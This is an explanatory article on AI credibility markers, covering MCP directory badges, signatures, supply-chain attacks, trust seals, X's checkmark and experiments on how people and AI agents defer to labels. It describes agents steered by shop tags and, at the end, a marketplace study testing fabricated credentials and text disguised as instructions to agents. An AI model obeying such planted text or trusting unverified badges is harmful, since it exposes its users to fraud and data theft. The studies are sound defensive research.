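# How badges, provenance labels, model cards and safety certificates for AI are exploited, and how to keep them reliable

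## What does a credibility marker claim about an AI system?

A credibility marker is any visible or machine-readable sign that someone has checked something about an AI system, a piece of its output, or a tool or agent that works with it. Examples include the checkmark beside a plug-in in an app directory, the label recording that a model generated a picture, the document a developer publishes about a new model's tests, and the certificate an auditor grants to an AI company. Some markers are only a symbol or a few words. Others are credentials, which an issuer grants to a named holder and anyone else can verify, usually with a digital signature.

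Credibility markers exist because checking takes effort, and few people or programs can do it afresh for every choice they make. In *Verified, not generated* (2026), a study of AI-written study materials in a university course, students used an "expert-verified" label as a shortcut in place of their own checking. They trusted the person who had checked the material, whom they knew from tutorials, rather than the model. A label naming a stranger might have carried less weight. With AI tools the checker is nearly always a stranger, so the value of a marker depends a good deal on exactly what that person checked.

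### Issuer, holder and relying party

Suppose a small travel company asks an AI agent to start sending booking confirmations. An agent is a program built on a language model that carries out tasks by itself, using other software. The agent searches a directory for an email tool and finds several from developers it has no record of. One has a checkmark and the word "verified". The agent connects that one, which then handles every confirmation the company sends.

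The directory's operator is the issuer, since it granted the badge after some sort of check. The email tool, together with its developer, is the holder. The agent is a relying party because it decided what to do partly based on the badge, and the company is one too because it will bear the loss if the decision was bad. These roles are older than AI. *Verifiable Credentials Overview* (Bernstein, Burnett and colleagues, 2025) explains them with a university degree, which the university issues, the graduate holds, and an employer's computer system verifies before the employer hires anyone.

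The badge's value depends on its scope, meaning what the issuer checked, on which version, for which use and until when. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, runs a directory much like the one in the example. It lists MCP servers, which are programs that offer their functions to AI applications through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol. A "Verified" checkmark there means that Anthropic tested the tools for quality and compatibility and that they met its directory policy at the time of review. Anthropic adds that this isn't a security audit, and that each tool's developer still controls it and can change it afterwards. Anthropic automatically scans every submission and may then choose listings for a slower review based on how useful they seem to its users, not how dangerous they could be.

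Even an issuer can be unclear about what its marker covers. One version of Anthropic's *Connectors directory* page describes a review of Verified connectors "for security, reliability, and compatibility", while another states that verification isn't a security audit. An agent that had read only the first of these would have had good reason to hand over the company's mail.

### Five claims

The travel company wants to know whether the tool is safe to use with its customers' messages. A marker can support any of five claims, but only the last answers that question.

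- Identity: the holder is who it appears to be. The email tool really comes from the firm whose name is on it.
- Integrity: the file is unaltered. The agent has installed exactly what the developer released.
- Authorisation: someone entitled to permit an action has permitted it. The company has allowed this agent to send mail from this address.
- Process: the holder built or runs the thing in a way that meets a stated standard.
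- Behaviour: the thing acts safely in use. The tool sends the messages it should and does nothing else with them.

### What a signature proves

Digital signatures usually provide the evidence for identity and integrity. A publisher's software generates two long numbers, a private key that the publisher keeps secret and a public key that it shares with everyone. To sign a file, the software combines the file's contents with the private key to produce a short string, the signature. Anyone can test the signature against the file and the public key, and the test fails if even one character of the file has changed. A pass therefore shows that somebody with access to the private key signed this exact file. It doesn't show whose key it is, because a fraudster can generate a pair of keys in a second and put any name on them.

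A certificate authority is an organisation that checks who controls a public key and then signs a certificate, a statement tying the key to a name. Browsers come with a list of authorities they accept, so a relying party that has never heard of a website can still check its certificate.

The check behind a certificate can be very limited, however. Aas (2015) described the most common kind of web certificate in *The CA's Role in Fighting Phishing and Malware*, written for Let's Encrypt shortly before it began issuing them. This kind certifies only that a public key belongs to a web domain, and covers nothing about the site's content, reputation or operator. People had asked how Let's Encrypt would keep phishing sites from getting certificates. Aas thought this was the wrong job for a certificate authority, because it sees little of a site's content and sites change faster than certificates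 can be issued and withdrawn. An attacker refused by one authority can also go to another, so screening is only as strict as the laxest authority. Let's Encrypt still screened applicants against Google's list of dangerous sites to reassure people, but stopped in January 2019.

Newer digital credentials have the same limit. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which writes technical standards for the web, states in its *Verifiable Credentials Data Model v2.0* (2024) that a credential being verifiable "does not imply the truth of claims encoded therein". A signature also protects only those who check it. In the experiments reported in *Do AI Coding Assistants Check Before They Install?* (2026), assistants took a step to verify research software in 8 of the 1,344 trials that offered them a trust signal.

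### Why proof of one claim doesn't prove the next

Some credibility markers make a claim about identity. The official registry of the Model Context Protocol ties each tool's name to a GitHub account or web domain that the publisher has shown it controls. The registry holds no code, only pointers to packages stored elsewhere, and it leaves security scanning to the services that store them and to the marketplaces that build on its list. Knowing who owns a name therefore doesn't establish what file it leads to. OSV's *CVE-2026-45781* describes a flaw, since repaired, that caused the registry to skip a package ownership check under some conditions. A publisher with a genuine name could have attached it to software that the publisher didn't control. Anthropic's directory requires no proof of domain ownership, but reviewers run the tools it marks as Verified. Both lists cover the same kind of software,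 but a registry listing is evidence of who controls a tool's name, while a Verified mark is evidence that reviewers have run the tool.

Integrity is easier to establish. Docker, whose software packages programs so that they run the same way on any machine, signs MCP servers in its catalogue, and a user can trace a signed server to a particular version of its source code. The signature identifies the file, but the travel company must still decide whether the tool may read a mailbox, because even an unaltered file can request far too much access. The company's permission isn't evidence of how the developer built the tool, since people authorise badly made software every day.

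An attack in May 2026 shows that some of these claims can hold while others fail. The attacker published 84 malicious files across 42 packages belonging to TanStack, a project that maintains free code libraries for web developers. Infosecurity Magazine's *Mini Shai-Hulud Hits TanStack npm Packages* cites a figure of more than 12 million weekly downloads for one of the packages. The campaign also reached packages of the AI company Mistral. The attacker had run code inside TanStack's automated release system and taken the short-lived token that the system uses to prove its identity. The malicious packages therefore came with genuine signed build records naming the right project and release procedure. They would have passed an identity check, and also an integrity check, because nobody had changed the files after signing. The token was real, but nobody at TanStack had authorised this use of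 it.

The accounts differ on process. Several reports said the packages met Level 3 of SLSA, a graded standard for how securely a system builds software. SLSA (2026), the project that maintains the standard, replied that the signatures were valid but the build system had never met Level 3, which requires it to isolate builds from one another and prevent them from accessing the signing identity. The records that come with npm, the service that distributes the packages, meet only Level 2, which doesn't require either. According to SLSA, a Level 3 system would have blocked this route. It still wouldn't show that the source code was free of malicious content, because a secure system can faithfully build a malicious program.

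Some broader evidence suggests that badges on AI tools reveal little about behaviour. *Stars Don't Save You*, a study by the security company TrendAI, combined an automated search for flaws in 9,695 MCP servers with data collected from four directories between November 2025 and March 2026. Leaving aside servers whose only fault was a lack of authentication, it found security issues in 2,259, a little under a quarter of the total. Servers that a directory had verified averaged nearly as many issues as the rest. The comparison is rough. People checked only a random sample of the automated findings, and TrendAI sells protection against these flaws. Directories also mean different things by "verified". Some inspect code, while others confirm ownership or count stars and visitors, so pooling them could hide a badge that works. Still, this is roughly the result one would expect if most of the badges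 rest on ownership or popularity.

*Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) proposes labelling "skills", add-on packages that give an agent new abilities, by how far their behaviour has been verified. A signature identifies who signed a skill but doesn't show whether the skill does what its description promises. The scheme therefore gives each skill one of four levels: unverified, declared, tested or formal. For an unverified skill, a person must approve every irreversible action. "Declared" means that a trusted signer has examined the contents and vouches that the skill's effects stay within a stated list of capabilities, and "formal" means that software has produced a machine-checkable proof of this. The levels are fixed because an agent might argue itself into more and more permission under a sliding trust score. Even the formal level proves only that a skill stays within its list, so an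 email skill with "send email" on its list could still send a customer's itinerary to the wrong person.

### Five kinds of marker

Platforms issue verification badges, most often to support a claim of identity. Microsoft's *Publisher verification* describes a typical one, a blue badge on the screen where a user grants an app access to an account. It means Microsoft has confirmed that the publisher is an authentic organisation. Microsoft warns that the badge doesn't indicate the app's quality or compliance with industry standards. Some badges establish less. In December 2025, the European Commission fined the platform X €120 million over a paid checkmark that didn't confirm who held the account, according to *European Commission imposes first fine under the DSA* (2025) by UKE, the Polish communications regulator.

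A provenance label is a record attached to a piece of content, giving its origin and any later changes. The maker of the camera, editing program or image generator usually sets it up to write and sign the record, as with the format known as content credentials. The label supports a claim of integrity and a limited claim of identity (which device or program signed). TanStack's build records supported the same claims for software.

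Developers write model cards about their own models, without an outside issuer, to set out each model's uses, tests and limits. A longer document about a deployed system is called a system card. Cards describe behaviour more directly than most markers do, but the reader has to trust the developer's choice of tests and its report of the results.

A safety certificate is a statement by an outside body, often an auditing firm, that a product, organisation or process meets a standard. It usually supports a claim about process rather than safety. ISO/IEC 42001, for instance, is an international standard for how an organisation manages its AI work, and a certificate under it doesn't guarantee how any particular model will behave.

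An agent credential supports authorisation. It records a delegation, which is a grant of limited authority from a person or organisation to an agent acting for them. They issue the credential themselves or have an identity service do it. In the running example, the travel company's agent presents the credential and the email service decides whether to accept it, whereas the badge goes in the opposite direction. Andrew Shikiar heads the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that sets standards for signing in without passwords. In the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026), he argues that a system for authorising agents needs a verifiable identity for every agent, a limit on what each transaction may do, and a way to trace actions to a person who can withdraw the authority.

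### Six ways a marker misleads

- Someone forges it. Researchers at OX Security altered extensions for code editors, among them the AI editor Cursor, and the extensions kept their "verified" status, as The Hacker News (2025) reported. (Microsoft replied that signature checks would keep such a file out of its own marketplace.)
- Someone obtains it without merit. In December 2022 Microsoft's *Threat actor consent phishing campaign abusing the verified publisher process* (2023) found fraudsters who had posed as real companies to get verified-publisher status, then used it to trick people into granting their apps access.
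- Someone steals it or takes it over with the product. ShotBird, a browser extension with a "Featured" flag from Google's store, passed to a new developer in early 2026 and turned malicious, according to The Hacker News (2026).
- The holder changes and keeps it. A fake email tool for the Postmark service earned a good record over a run of harmless versions, then began copying users' messages to an outsider.
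- The relying party reads it as covering more than it does. Many people, as Aas noted, take a website's certificate as a sign that the site is reputable or safe.
- A lookalike imitates the holder. Attackers cloned a tool that connects AI assistants to data from Oura's health-tracking rings and surrounded it with fake contributors, a case that Paganini (2026), in *SmartLoader hackers clone Oura MCP project to spread StealC malware*, describes.

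Better cryptography helps mainly against forgery. Microsoft did grant the badges that the fraudsters used, and TanStack's own release system attested to the malicious packages, so a relying party that checked every signature would have accepted them all. A signature check helps against a lookalike only if the agent already knows which publisher's name to expect, and an agent choosing an unfamiliar email tool from a directory generally doesn't.

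## Why do paid and easily won badges attract the wrong holders?

The fraudsters who obtained Microsoft's verified-publisher badge went to some trouble for it, because any badge that people trust is worth money to a fraudster. The number of fraudsters who get one depends on how much they must spend and risk.

### The signalling condition

The economist Michael Spence worked out the logic in 1973, using education as his example. Employers can't observe a job applicant's ability directly, so they look at degrees. Spence showed that a degree can be informative even if students learn nothing useful from it, as long as less able people find it harder to earn. If it were equally hard for everyone, everyone who stood to gain would get one, and employers would learn nothing from it.

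The same reasoning applies to badges. A badge separates honest holders from dishonest ones only if it costs the dishonest more than it is worth to them:

*c* + *pL* > *V*

Here *c* is the cost of obtaining the badge, *p* is the chance that someone catches a dishonest holder, *L* is what that holder then loses, and *V* is what the badge is worth to them. The badge must also be worth its price to honest holders, or only dishonest ones will get it.

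Suppose a crooked developer has built an email tool that copies customers' messages, and expects a "verified" badge to bring in an extra $500. The badge costs $8. The directory has a 2% chance of catching the developer, who would then lose $1,000 through frozen payments and a banned account. The expected cost is 8 + 0.02 × 1,000, or $28. The developer comes out $472 ahead on average, so the fee and the risk of being caught are too small to be a deterrent.

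The directory would need to charge more than $480 to deter cheats through its fee. Honest developers would have to pay that too, and many would drop out, since a badge may well earn less for an honest tool than for one that steals data. Stronger detection or penalties would fall mainly on cheats. If the fee stayed at $8, the directory would have to catch just over 49% of dishonest holders, or keep catching 2% and make each one it catches lose more than $24,600.

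A badge can also become unreliable because people have come to trust it, even if nobody weakens the check behind it. When the directory was new and few people looked at its badges, one might have been worth only $20 to a fraudster. The same $28 expected cost would have kept fraudsters out, so the badge would have been reliable, and people would have learned to rely on it. Companies might then have told their agents to install only verified tools, and the directory might have listed those tools first. Each of these steps raises *V*, and once *V* passes $28, fraud pays.

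### Who applies, and who passes

The signalling condition concerns a single applicant's decision, but a relying party needs to know how likely a tool with a badge is to be honest. That depends on who applies as well as on how good the check is.

Suppose there are 10,000 developers, 90% of them honest. Most honest developers already have customers and see little need for a badge, so only 10% of them apply. Dishonest developers need the credibility a badge would give them, so 60% of them apply. The issuer's check is fairly good and passes 95% of the honest applicants and 40% of the dishonest ones.

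| | Honest | Dishonest | Share honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| All developers | 9,000 | 1,000 | 90% |
| Applicants | 900 | 600 | 60% |
| With a badge | 855 | 240 | 78% |
| Without a badge | 8,145 | 760 | 91% |

An agent that picked a badged tool over an unbadged one would more than double its risk of getting a dishonest developer, from about 9% to 22%. This is adverse selection, the tendency of those who least deserve a marker to seek it most. The check raised the honest share from 60% of applicants to 78% of holders, but that didn't make up for the high share of dishonest applicants.

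A badge should raise a relying party's confidence only if honest developers are more likely to hold one than dishonest developers are. In the example, 9.5% of honest developers have a badge, compared with 24% of dishonest ones. If the same developers applied, the issuer would have to pass fewer than 16% of the dishonest applicants for the badge to be evidence of honesty.

### TRUSTe's privacy seal

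Something like this happened with website trust seals in the 2000s. TRUSTe, the best-known of several organisations that sold them, charged websites up to $7,999 a year to display a seal for their privacy practices. *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) compared TRUSTe's list of members with data on how about half a million popular sites behaved. The data came from the company SiteAdvisor, whose software visited sites automatically, entered a fresh email address in each form it found and counted the messages that followed. It also downloaded the programs on offer and installed each on a separate virtual computer to look for spyware.

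Of the 924 certified sites, 50 (5.4%) were untrustworthy by these tests, compared with 2.5% of uncertified sites. The gap remained when Edelman allowed for each site's popularity and whether its address was .com or .org. It could still have arisen because TRUSTe's members ran more complicated sites, which have more ways to fail an automated test. But certified sites also did worse when Edelman compared only sites with sign-up forms or downloads.

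However, the tests didn't match the seal's scope. TRUSTe's rules didn't limit how much email a site could send or what software it could offer, so a site could fail SiteAdvisor's tests while keeping every promise the seal covered. Edelman replied that visitors take a seal as a general sign of good conduct. This reasonably defends using the comparison to measure how far the seal misled people, but it defends less well using it to measure how well TRUSTe applied its own rules. The paper discloses that Edelman sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

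TRUSTe (2006) disputed an earlier version of the study, calling its own processes rigorous. It said that 12% of applicants failed to earn a certificate and that every successful applicant had to make changes first. But a refusal rate is weak evidence unless we know who applied. The imaginary issuer in the table above rejects 27% of its applicants, yet its badge holders are still less trustworthy on average than those without the badge.

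Edelman's account of TRUSTe in *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness* suggests that *p*, the chance of getting caught, was close to zero. TRUSTe relied mostly on sites' descriptions of their own practices and on complaints from users. It had revoked two certificates in ten years. From January 2003 it received 3,416 complaints and concluded that none of them required a member to change anything. It also had little reason to look harder because, as Edelman points out, an issuer that charges for each certificate earns nothing by rejecting an applicant. Auditors hired by AI companies to certify them face the same problem.

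The seal seems to have got worse as it grew. None of TRUSTe's 28 members in January 1998 were untrustworthy by SiteAdvisor's later tests. The untrustworthy share was 1.8% of 1,467 members in January 2000 and 3.4% of 1,554 in January 2006. (The 2006 figure is lower than 5.4% because it includes members outside the list of popular sites.) Edelman had no record of how sites behaved in earlier years and assumed they hadn't changed, so the trend is only suggestive. It fits an explanation Edelman gives for why a poor seal can survive. Reputable early members build its good name, visitors are slow to notice the change, and doubtful sites profit in the meantime.

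The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, later brought a case against TRUSTe, which had promised to recheck its members every year. According to the FTC (2015), TRUSTe skipped this more than 1,000 times between 2006 and 2013, and it also misrepresented itself as a non-profit organisation. TRUSTe settled, and the final order forbids it from misrepresenting its certification process or corporate status. A site that nobody rechecks can change its practices and keep its seal, although the case concerned a different failing and doesn't establish that Edelman's figures are right.

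### X's blue checkmark

TRUSTe's check was weak, whereas Twitter removed the identity check behind its blue checkmark but kept the symbol, which people already trusted. The checkmark originally went to accounts that Twitter judged active, notable and authentic. If ten accounts used the same actor's name, the checkmark showed which one was real.

In November 2022, Twitter began selling its checkmark as part of an $8 monthly subscription. Within days, people had bought it for accounts impersonating companies, politicians and athletes. One posed as the drug maker Eli Lilly and announced that insulin was now free, and the real company apologised for the confusion. Twitter paused the sales and relaunched the subscription in December. Kaspersky's *Scammers with blue checkmarks on Twitter X* recounts that, for the next few months, bought checkmarks appeared alongside those that Twitter had granted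 after verification. Twitter began removing the older checkmarks in April 2023.

According to X, the checkmark now means an account has an active Premium subscription and meets certain eligibility rules. It doesn't mean that X has checked the owner's ID. The rules provide some protection, since an account needs a confirmed phone number and must show no signs of deception or spam. If the owner changes the account's name or photo, the checkmark also disappears until X reviews the account again, which makes it harder to buy a checkmark under one name and then switch to somebody else's.

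A scammer may still find a paid checkmark on X worth buying. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, notes that a subscription costs almost nothing compared with the proceeds of a successful investment scam, and that X also seems to show subscribers' posts more widely. BEUC gives a starting price of $3 a month. X's list of features includes the checkmark only from the second tier up, so the badge may cost somewhat more, but hardly enough to change the comparison. The main deterrent is the risk of losing the account, and a scammer can open another.

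The European Commission imposed its €120 million fine on X in December 2025 under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. According to Brussels Signal (2026), €45 million of that was for the checkmark. The rest was for shortcomings in X's public archive of advertisements and in researchers' access to its data. As UKE explains, the law doesn't require a platform to verify its users, but X broke it by suggesting that it had verified them.

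The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 5.12.2025* (2025) accuses X of misappropriating the meaning that Twitter's checkmark had acquired over the years and that similar symbols have across the industry. It also says that X knew the "verified" status was deceptive, explained it poorly and had a financial incentive to keep it. X replied that Twitter's old scheme had faults too and that any verification system makes mistakes. Neither point is a strong defence of calling accounts "verified" when nobody has identified their owners.

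The Commission rejected X's better argument, which was that people generally knew what the checkmark had come to mean. If they did, it would be of little use to an impersonator, and selling it would do little harm. The Commission relied partly on a survey of users, which X said proved little. BEUC notes that people on X still regularly call these accounts "verified users". That is casual evidence, but their use of the term isn't surprising, because X changed what the checkmark meant without changing how it looked.

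Republicans on the US House Judiciary Committee obtained the text of the decision and released it in January 2026, months before the Commission published it, and called its reasoning "weak and a pretext for censorship", Tech Policy Press reported. They singled out one of its examples, a parody Donald Duck account with a checkmark. The example shows that X wasn't confirming identities, but it isn't good evidence of harm, since few people would think the account was genuine.

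X, its parent companies and Musk himself appealed to the EU's General Court in February 2026. In March, Bloomberg's *Musk’s X to Alter Verification System in Europe, Commission Says* (2026) reported that X had also proposed changes to the checkmark. In the European Economic Area, X now calls the accounts "Premium" instead of "verified", and tells users on its help page that "It's business as usual". In July the Commission accepted X's plan to fix the other two breaches. *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (Cook and Chan, 2026) reported that the US Justice Department applied in September to support the appeal. The department argued that the Commission was trying to extend its authority to American companies outside its jurisdiction. The Commission replied that it had plenty of evidence and was ready to defend its decision in court.

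The new label could help by lowering *V* in the signalling condition. If readers notice it, they will trust the checkmark less. The other terms, *c*, *p* and *L*, stay the same because the checkmark is no harder to get. An issuer that can't afford a better check can at least describe its current one accurately. But a reader scrolling through posts sees the familiar blue symbol and may never notice the word "Premium".

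### Facebook Verified and the case for cheap checks

Meta took a different approach with Facebook Verified, a free badge it announced on 24 July 2026. To get it, a user records a video selfie, and facial recognition software checks the face. MediaPost's *Facebook Launches Free Anti-Fraud Badge* (2026) describes it as a way for people to prove they are real as AI-generated accounts multiply.

In *Meta's new “Facebook Verified” badge*, Babbs and Stewardson (2026) examine the scheme for Clean Up the Internet, a British group that campaigns against the abuse of anonymous accounts. They welcome a badge that is free and visible. Their main objection is that Meta appears to compare the face in a user's video with the face on the user's account, without consulting an independent source such as an identity document. If so, a match would show that the two faces are alike, but it wouldn't establish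 the person's name. Meta also hasn't explained how it would detect a synthetic face, how many accounts one face can verify, or whether it will check again when an account changes. It has published little about the scheme beyond a short blog post, so it may have safeguards that it hasn't described.

Even so, there is a good argument for giving a simple check to as many people as possible. In the earlier example, the badge misled people mainly because few honest developers had applied. Suppose the badge were free and the directory prompted everyone to get it, so that 60% of honest developers applied, the same share as among dishonest ones. With the same check, 5,130 honest developers and 240 dishonest ones would pass. Of the developers with a badge, 96% would be honest, compared with 84% of those without one. Even if every dishonest developer applied, 93% of those with a badge would be honest.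 Getting more honest developers to apply can therefore improve a badge's reliability as much as making the check stricter.

Strict checks have trouble reaching that many people. Edelman also studied the privacy seal of BBBOnLine, which evaluated applicants more thoroughly than TRUSTe did and required them to belong to a local Better Business Bureau, an association that handles complaints about businesses. Only 3 of its 287 certified sites in the data (about 1%) were untrustworthy, although with so few sites the difference from uncertified ones wasn't statistically significant. But BBBOnLine had a backlog of applications and had issued only 631 privacy seals, so visitors to most sites got no help from it. It later closed the programme to new applicants. Its less demanding Reliability seal had about 50,000 members, which were somewhat less trustworthy than the sites with the privacy seal.

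The calculation for cheap checks assumes one badge per person, but Meta hasn't stated a limit. If each of the 240 dishonest holders used one face to verify ten accounts, only 68% of the badged accounts would be honest. A limit of one account per face would force a fraudster to find or fake a new face for each account, so larger frauds would cost more, while honest users would still pay nothing.

Wide verification also gives swindlers more reason to get past the check. The UK's Online Safety Act requires the largest platforms to let adults verify their identity and filter out accounts that haven't done so. If many people switch on that filter, a swindler without a badge will struggle to reach them, which raises *V*. Babbs and Stewardson worry that the rules for the check won't keep pace. Ofcom, the British regulator, has proposed guidance for judging a scheme largely against the platform's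 own stated purpose, and they think Facebook Verified would arguably meet much of it despite its gaps. They think the scheme is most likely to fall short on reliability, where the draft guidance is most substantive. The filter would also hide honest users who would rather not give Meta a scan of their face.

Cheap checks work best when the claim is narrow enough for software to test directly. Let's Encrypt gives anyone free web certificates. A fraudster can get one for their own domain, but getting one for a bank's domain is much harder because they would have to show that they control it. The certificate is free for an honest applicant and very hard to get for someone who lies about controlling the domain, as the signalling condition requires. No comparably cheap test can establish that a website, or an AI tool, is trustworthy in general.

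## How far do people and AI agents defer to a badge?

A badge's value to a dishonest holder, *V* in the signalling condition, depends on how much it influences others' choices. Researchers can measure this influence by showing people or AI agents the same items with and without a badge and comparing their choices. The most useful experiments assign the badge at random, so that any difference comes from the badge rather than the quality of the items that carry it.

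### What people infer from a label

Putting warnings on some items can make the unlabelled ones seem more accurate. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020), in *The Implied Truth Effect*, tested this with the kind of warning Facebook had begun attaching to fake news. They asked 5,271 Americans to rate the accuracy of 24 headlines, half of them false. For some participants, six of the twelve false headlines carried the words "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers". On a scale from 0 to 1, the warnings lowered the average rating of the headlines that carried them from 0.220 to 0.187. But the average rating rose from 0.220 to 0.229 for false headlines without a warning, and from 0.530 to 0.542 for true ones. These changes are small, but the unwanted effect was about a third the size of the intended one, and on a real platform far more items go without a warning than get one.

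The effects were larger in a second experiment, which asked 1,568 social media users whether they would share each headline. This time a red "FALSE" stamp marked 12 of the 16 false headlines. Without any stamps, participants were willing to share 29.8% of the false headlines. With stamps, they were willing to share 16.1% of the stamped false headlines and 36.2% of the unstamped ones.

Participants had good reason to trust unstamped headlines more. The researchers had told them that fact-checkers had examined three-quarters of the headlines, and that unchecked headlines would look the same as true ones. Once 12 false headlines were stamped, 16 of the remaining 20 were true, compared with half of the full set. The inference was right on average, but it also led participants to trust the four unstamped false headlines more. For another group, the researchers also stamped "TRUE" on 12 of the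 16 true headlines. This left four true and four false headlines unstamped, so participants could no longer infer accuracy from a missing stamp. The effect disappeared and even reversed slightly. If a directory of AI tools flags only the bad ones it has found, users may likewise place more trust in tools that nobody has examined. A visible "not checked" status would probably help.

Labels on AI-generated content have a similar side effect. In *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025) showed 24 simulated social media posts, each pairing an image with a claim, to 1,354 people in the US and the EU. Half of the images were AI-generated. Half of the claims were true for each kind of image, so knowing that an image came from AI did not help people judge the claim. One group saw no labels, a second saw "AI-Generated" on every AI image, and a third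 saw labels that were wrong for a third of the posts.

Participants treated the label as a sign of falsehood anyway. They correctly rejected false claims shown with AI images 84.9% of the time if the image had a label and 82.1% if it didn't. But the groups with labels were also less likely to believe true claims illustrated with AI images, and more likely to believe false claims illustrated with human-made ones. The fitted model's coefficients imply shifts of very roughly five and three percentage points, respectively. Overall, labels made people slightly worse at telling true claims from false. The researchers measured this with *d′*, which compares how often someone accepts true claims with how often they accept false ones and is zero for someone guessing. It was 0.47 without labels and 0.41 with them, a difference that only just reached statistical significance.

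Doubts about the labels didn't stop people from using them. In the group whose labels were all correct, 67.3% thought they had seen unlabeled AI images, although there were none. The group with faulty labels still followed the labels on AI images. Of those who had seen labels, 75.7% wanted them on real platforms.

Most other research also finds that AI labels make people more sceptical, though the effects vary. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) used a probability sample of UK adults, which should represent the population better than the volunteers in most such studies. Half the participants saw a text labelled as AI-generated. The label lowered the text's perceived accuracy but had limited other effects. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites 13 preregistered experiments, with more than 3,000 participants in total, in which disclosing the use of AI reduced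 trust. Labels may change behaviour less than belief. According to *Unspectacular Feed* (2026), Wittenberg and colleagues found that labels stating an AI origin reduced belief in misleading posts but had little effect on whether people intended to engage with those posts.

A label's effect also depends on what people believe about the items around it. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes an experiment in which Jakesch and colleagues presented the same human-written Airbnb profiles as written by either a person or an AI. Attributing the profiles to AI lowered trust only when participants believed they were seeing a mix of human-written and AI-written profiles.

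There is less evidence about content credentials. In an experiment by Feng and colleagues (cited by Höltervennhoff and colleagues), participants who saw similar provenance indicators confused the credibility of the indicator with that of the content. They mistook a claim about origin for a claim about truth. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) warns that overselling the technology could encourage people to trust it too much. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) leaves for future research how people respond when only some of what they see has credentials, as is the case on every real platform.

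### A shop's own recommendation

Markers can have much larger effects on AI agents than on people, although the tasks have been too different for a direct comparison. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock online shop called ACES and told AI agents to choose a good product for a typical person. Each agent saw a page of eight products in two rows of four. The study covered eight categories, including toothpaste and washing machines, with about 500 versions of the page for each category.

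Every version put the products in a random order and randomly altered their prices, ratings and numbers of reviews. One product had an "Overall Pick" tag, which looked like the shop's own recommendation. Between one and four others were tagged "Sponsored", and another had a tag saying only a few were left. Each tag went to a random product, so its effect couldn't reflect hidden differences in quality.

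The researchers analysed the choices with a conditional logit model. It gives each product a score, *U*, which adds up the influence of its position, tags, price, rating, reviews and inherent appeal. The chance that the agent chooses product *j* is

*P*(*j*) = exp(*U*<sub>*j*</sub>) / [exp(*U*<sub>1</sub>) + … + exp(*U*<sub>8</sub>)]

With the Overall Pick tag, a product with a 10% chance of selection would rise to 24.3% with Claude Sonnet 4, 19.9% with GPT-4.1 and 42.6% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. A tag that adds β to a product's score multiplies its odds of selection by exp(β). For Claude Sonnet 4, the tag added 1.06, which multiplies the odds by about 2.9, from 0.11 (1 to 9) to 0.32.

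The agents penalized the "Sponsored" tag, which lowered the 10% chance to 8.9% with Claude Sonnet 4, 8.0% with GPT-4.1 and 7.9% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. They seem to have distinguished recommendations from advertisements.

The value of a tag can also be measured by how far a seller who gets it could raise the price without losing sales. Because the score depends on the logarithm of price, multiplying the price by exp(β<sub>tag</sub> / |β<sub>price</sub>|) cancels the tag's contribution. For Claude Sonnet 4 that is exp(1.060 / 1.623), or 1.92, so a $20 product with the tag could sell for about $38 and be as attractive as it was at $20 without it. The increase was 92% for Claude Sonnet 4, 65% for GPT-4.1 and 138% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. An extra 0.1 on the product's rating was worth 35%, 67% and 28% respectively, so the tag was worth about as much as a tenth of a star for GPT-4.1 and far more for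 Gemini.

The largest price figures, 92% and 138%, should be treated with caution. About 95% of the experiment's random price changes fell between a 44% cut and an 80% increase, so there is little direct evidence of what an agent would do if a price more than doubled. Both figures assume that the relationship between price and choice keeps the same shape beyond that range. The tag's effect on the chance of selection doesn't depend on this assumption.

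The tag's influence also depended heavily on the agent's instructions and on how it saw the shop. The table shows how likely an agent was to select a product with an Overall Pick tag if the product would have had a 10% chance without it. Some of the percentages come from applying the formula above to Allouah and colleagues' coefficients.

| Setting | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
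|---|---|---|---|
| Web page, August 2025 | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Web page, September 2025 | 23.4% | 19.6% | 49.6% |
| Web page, told to ignore position | 18.1% | 16.6% | 32.8% |
| Web page, also told that the user is price-sensitive | 9.9% | 10.8% | 12.9% |
| Text-only list | 58.4% | 55.6% | 72.7% |
| Text-only list, told to ignore position and that the user is price-sensitive | 14.2% | 11.1% | 22.1% |

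The instruction to ignore position barely reduced agents' preference for certain places on the page, but agents given it also responded somewhat less to the tag. This may be because the instruction also listed what the agent should consider, ending with "perhaps tags". Telling the agent that the user cared about price had a much greater effect. The agents then had a clear criterion and a price beside every product, so they had little need for the shop's recommendation.

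Someone choosing software for an agent can't rely on the same remedy. A listing shows the price, but an email tool's listing doesn't show whether the tool will copy messages to an outsider. ACES didn't test this, but an agent told to pick a safe tool might give more weight to a "verified" badge, because it is the only thing in the listing that seems to bear on safety.

The text-only results may be more relevant to such an agent than the web page results, because the models received a structured list of products without images, similar to what a program gets when it searches a directory of tools. The recommendation tag raised a product's chance of being chosen from 10% to more than half with all three models, though the Gemini estimate rests on only 100 versions per category. The models may have given the tag more weight because they had fewer other cues to consider.

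An agent may be right to follow a shop's recommendation, since a real shop may have good reasons for making it. In this experiment, the recommended product was chosen at random, but the agents had no way to know that. The experiment measures how much a shop could steer them, whether or not it deserved their trust.

The models are also from 2025, so the ACES percentages shouldn't be read as estimates for current agents. Even a minor update can alter such results. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model went from slightly favouring the bottom row to favouring the top one. *Nudging Decision Models* (2026) applies a related test to three 2026 models, with a "highest customer satisfaction" label on one of two groceries, but its design is too different to count as a replication of ACES.

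### Awards that sellers invent

Agents can be much more sceptical when a seller praises itself. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a study led by Microsoft, simulated a market in which some agents shopped on behalf of customers and others represented restaurants or building contractors. In one test, a business added invented credentials to its description. A restaurant, for example, claimed a place in the Michelin Guide, a James Beard award nomination and a top rating from the health department. Other tests used made-up customer reviews, scare stories about competitors, or text disguised as instructions to the agent.

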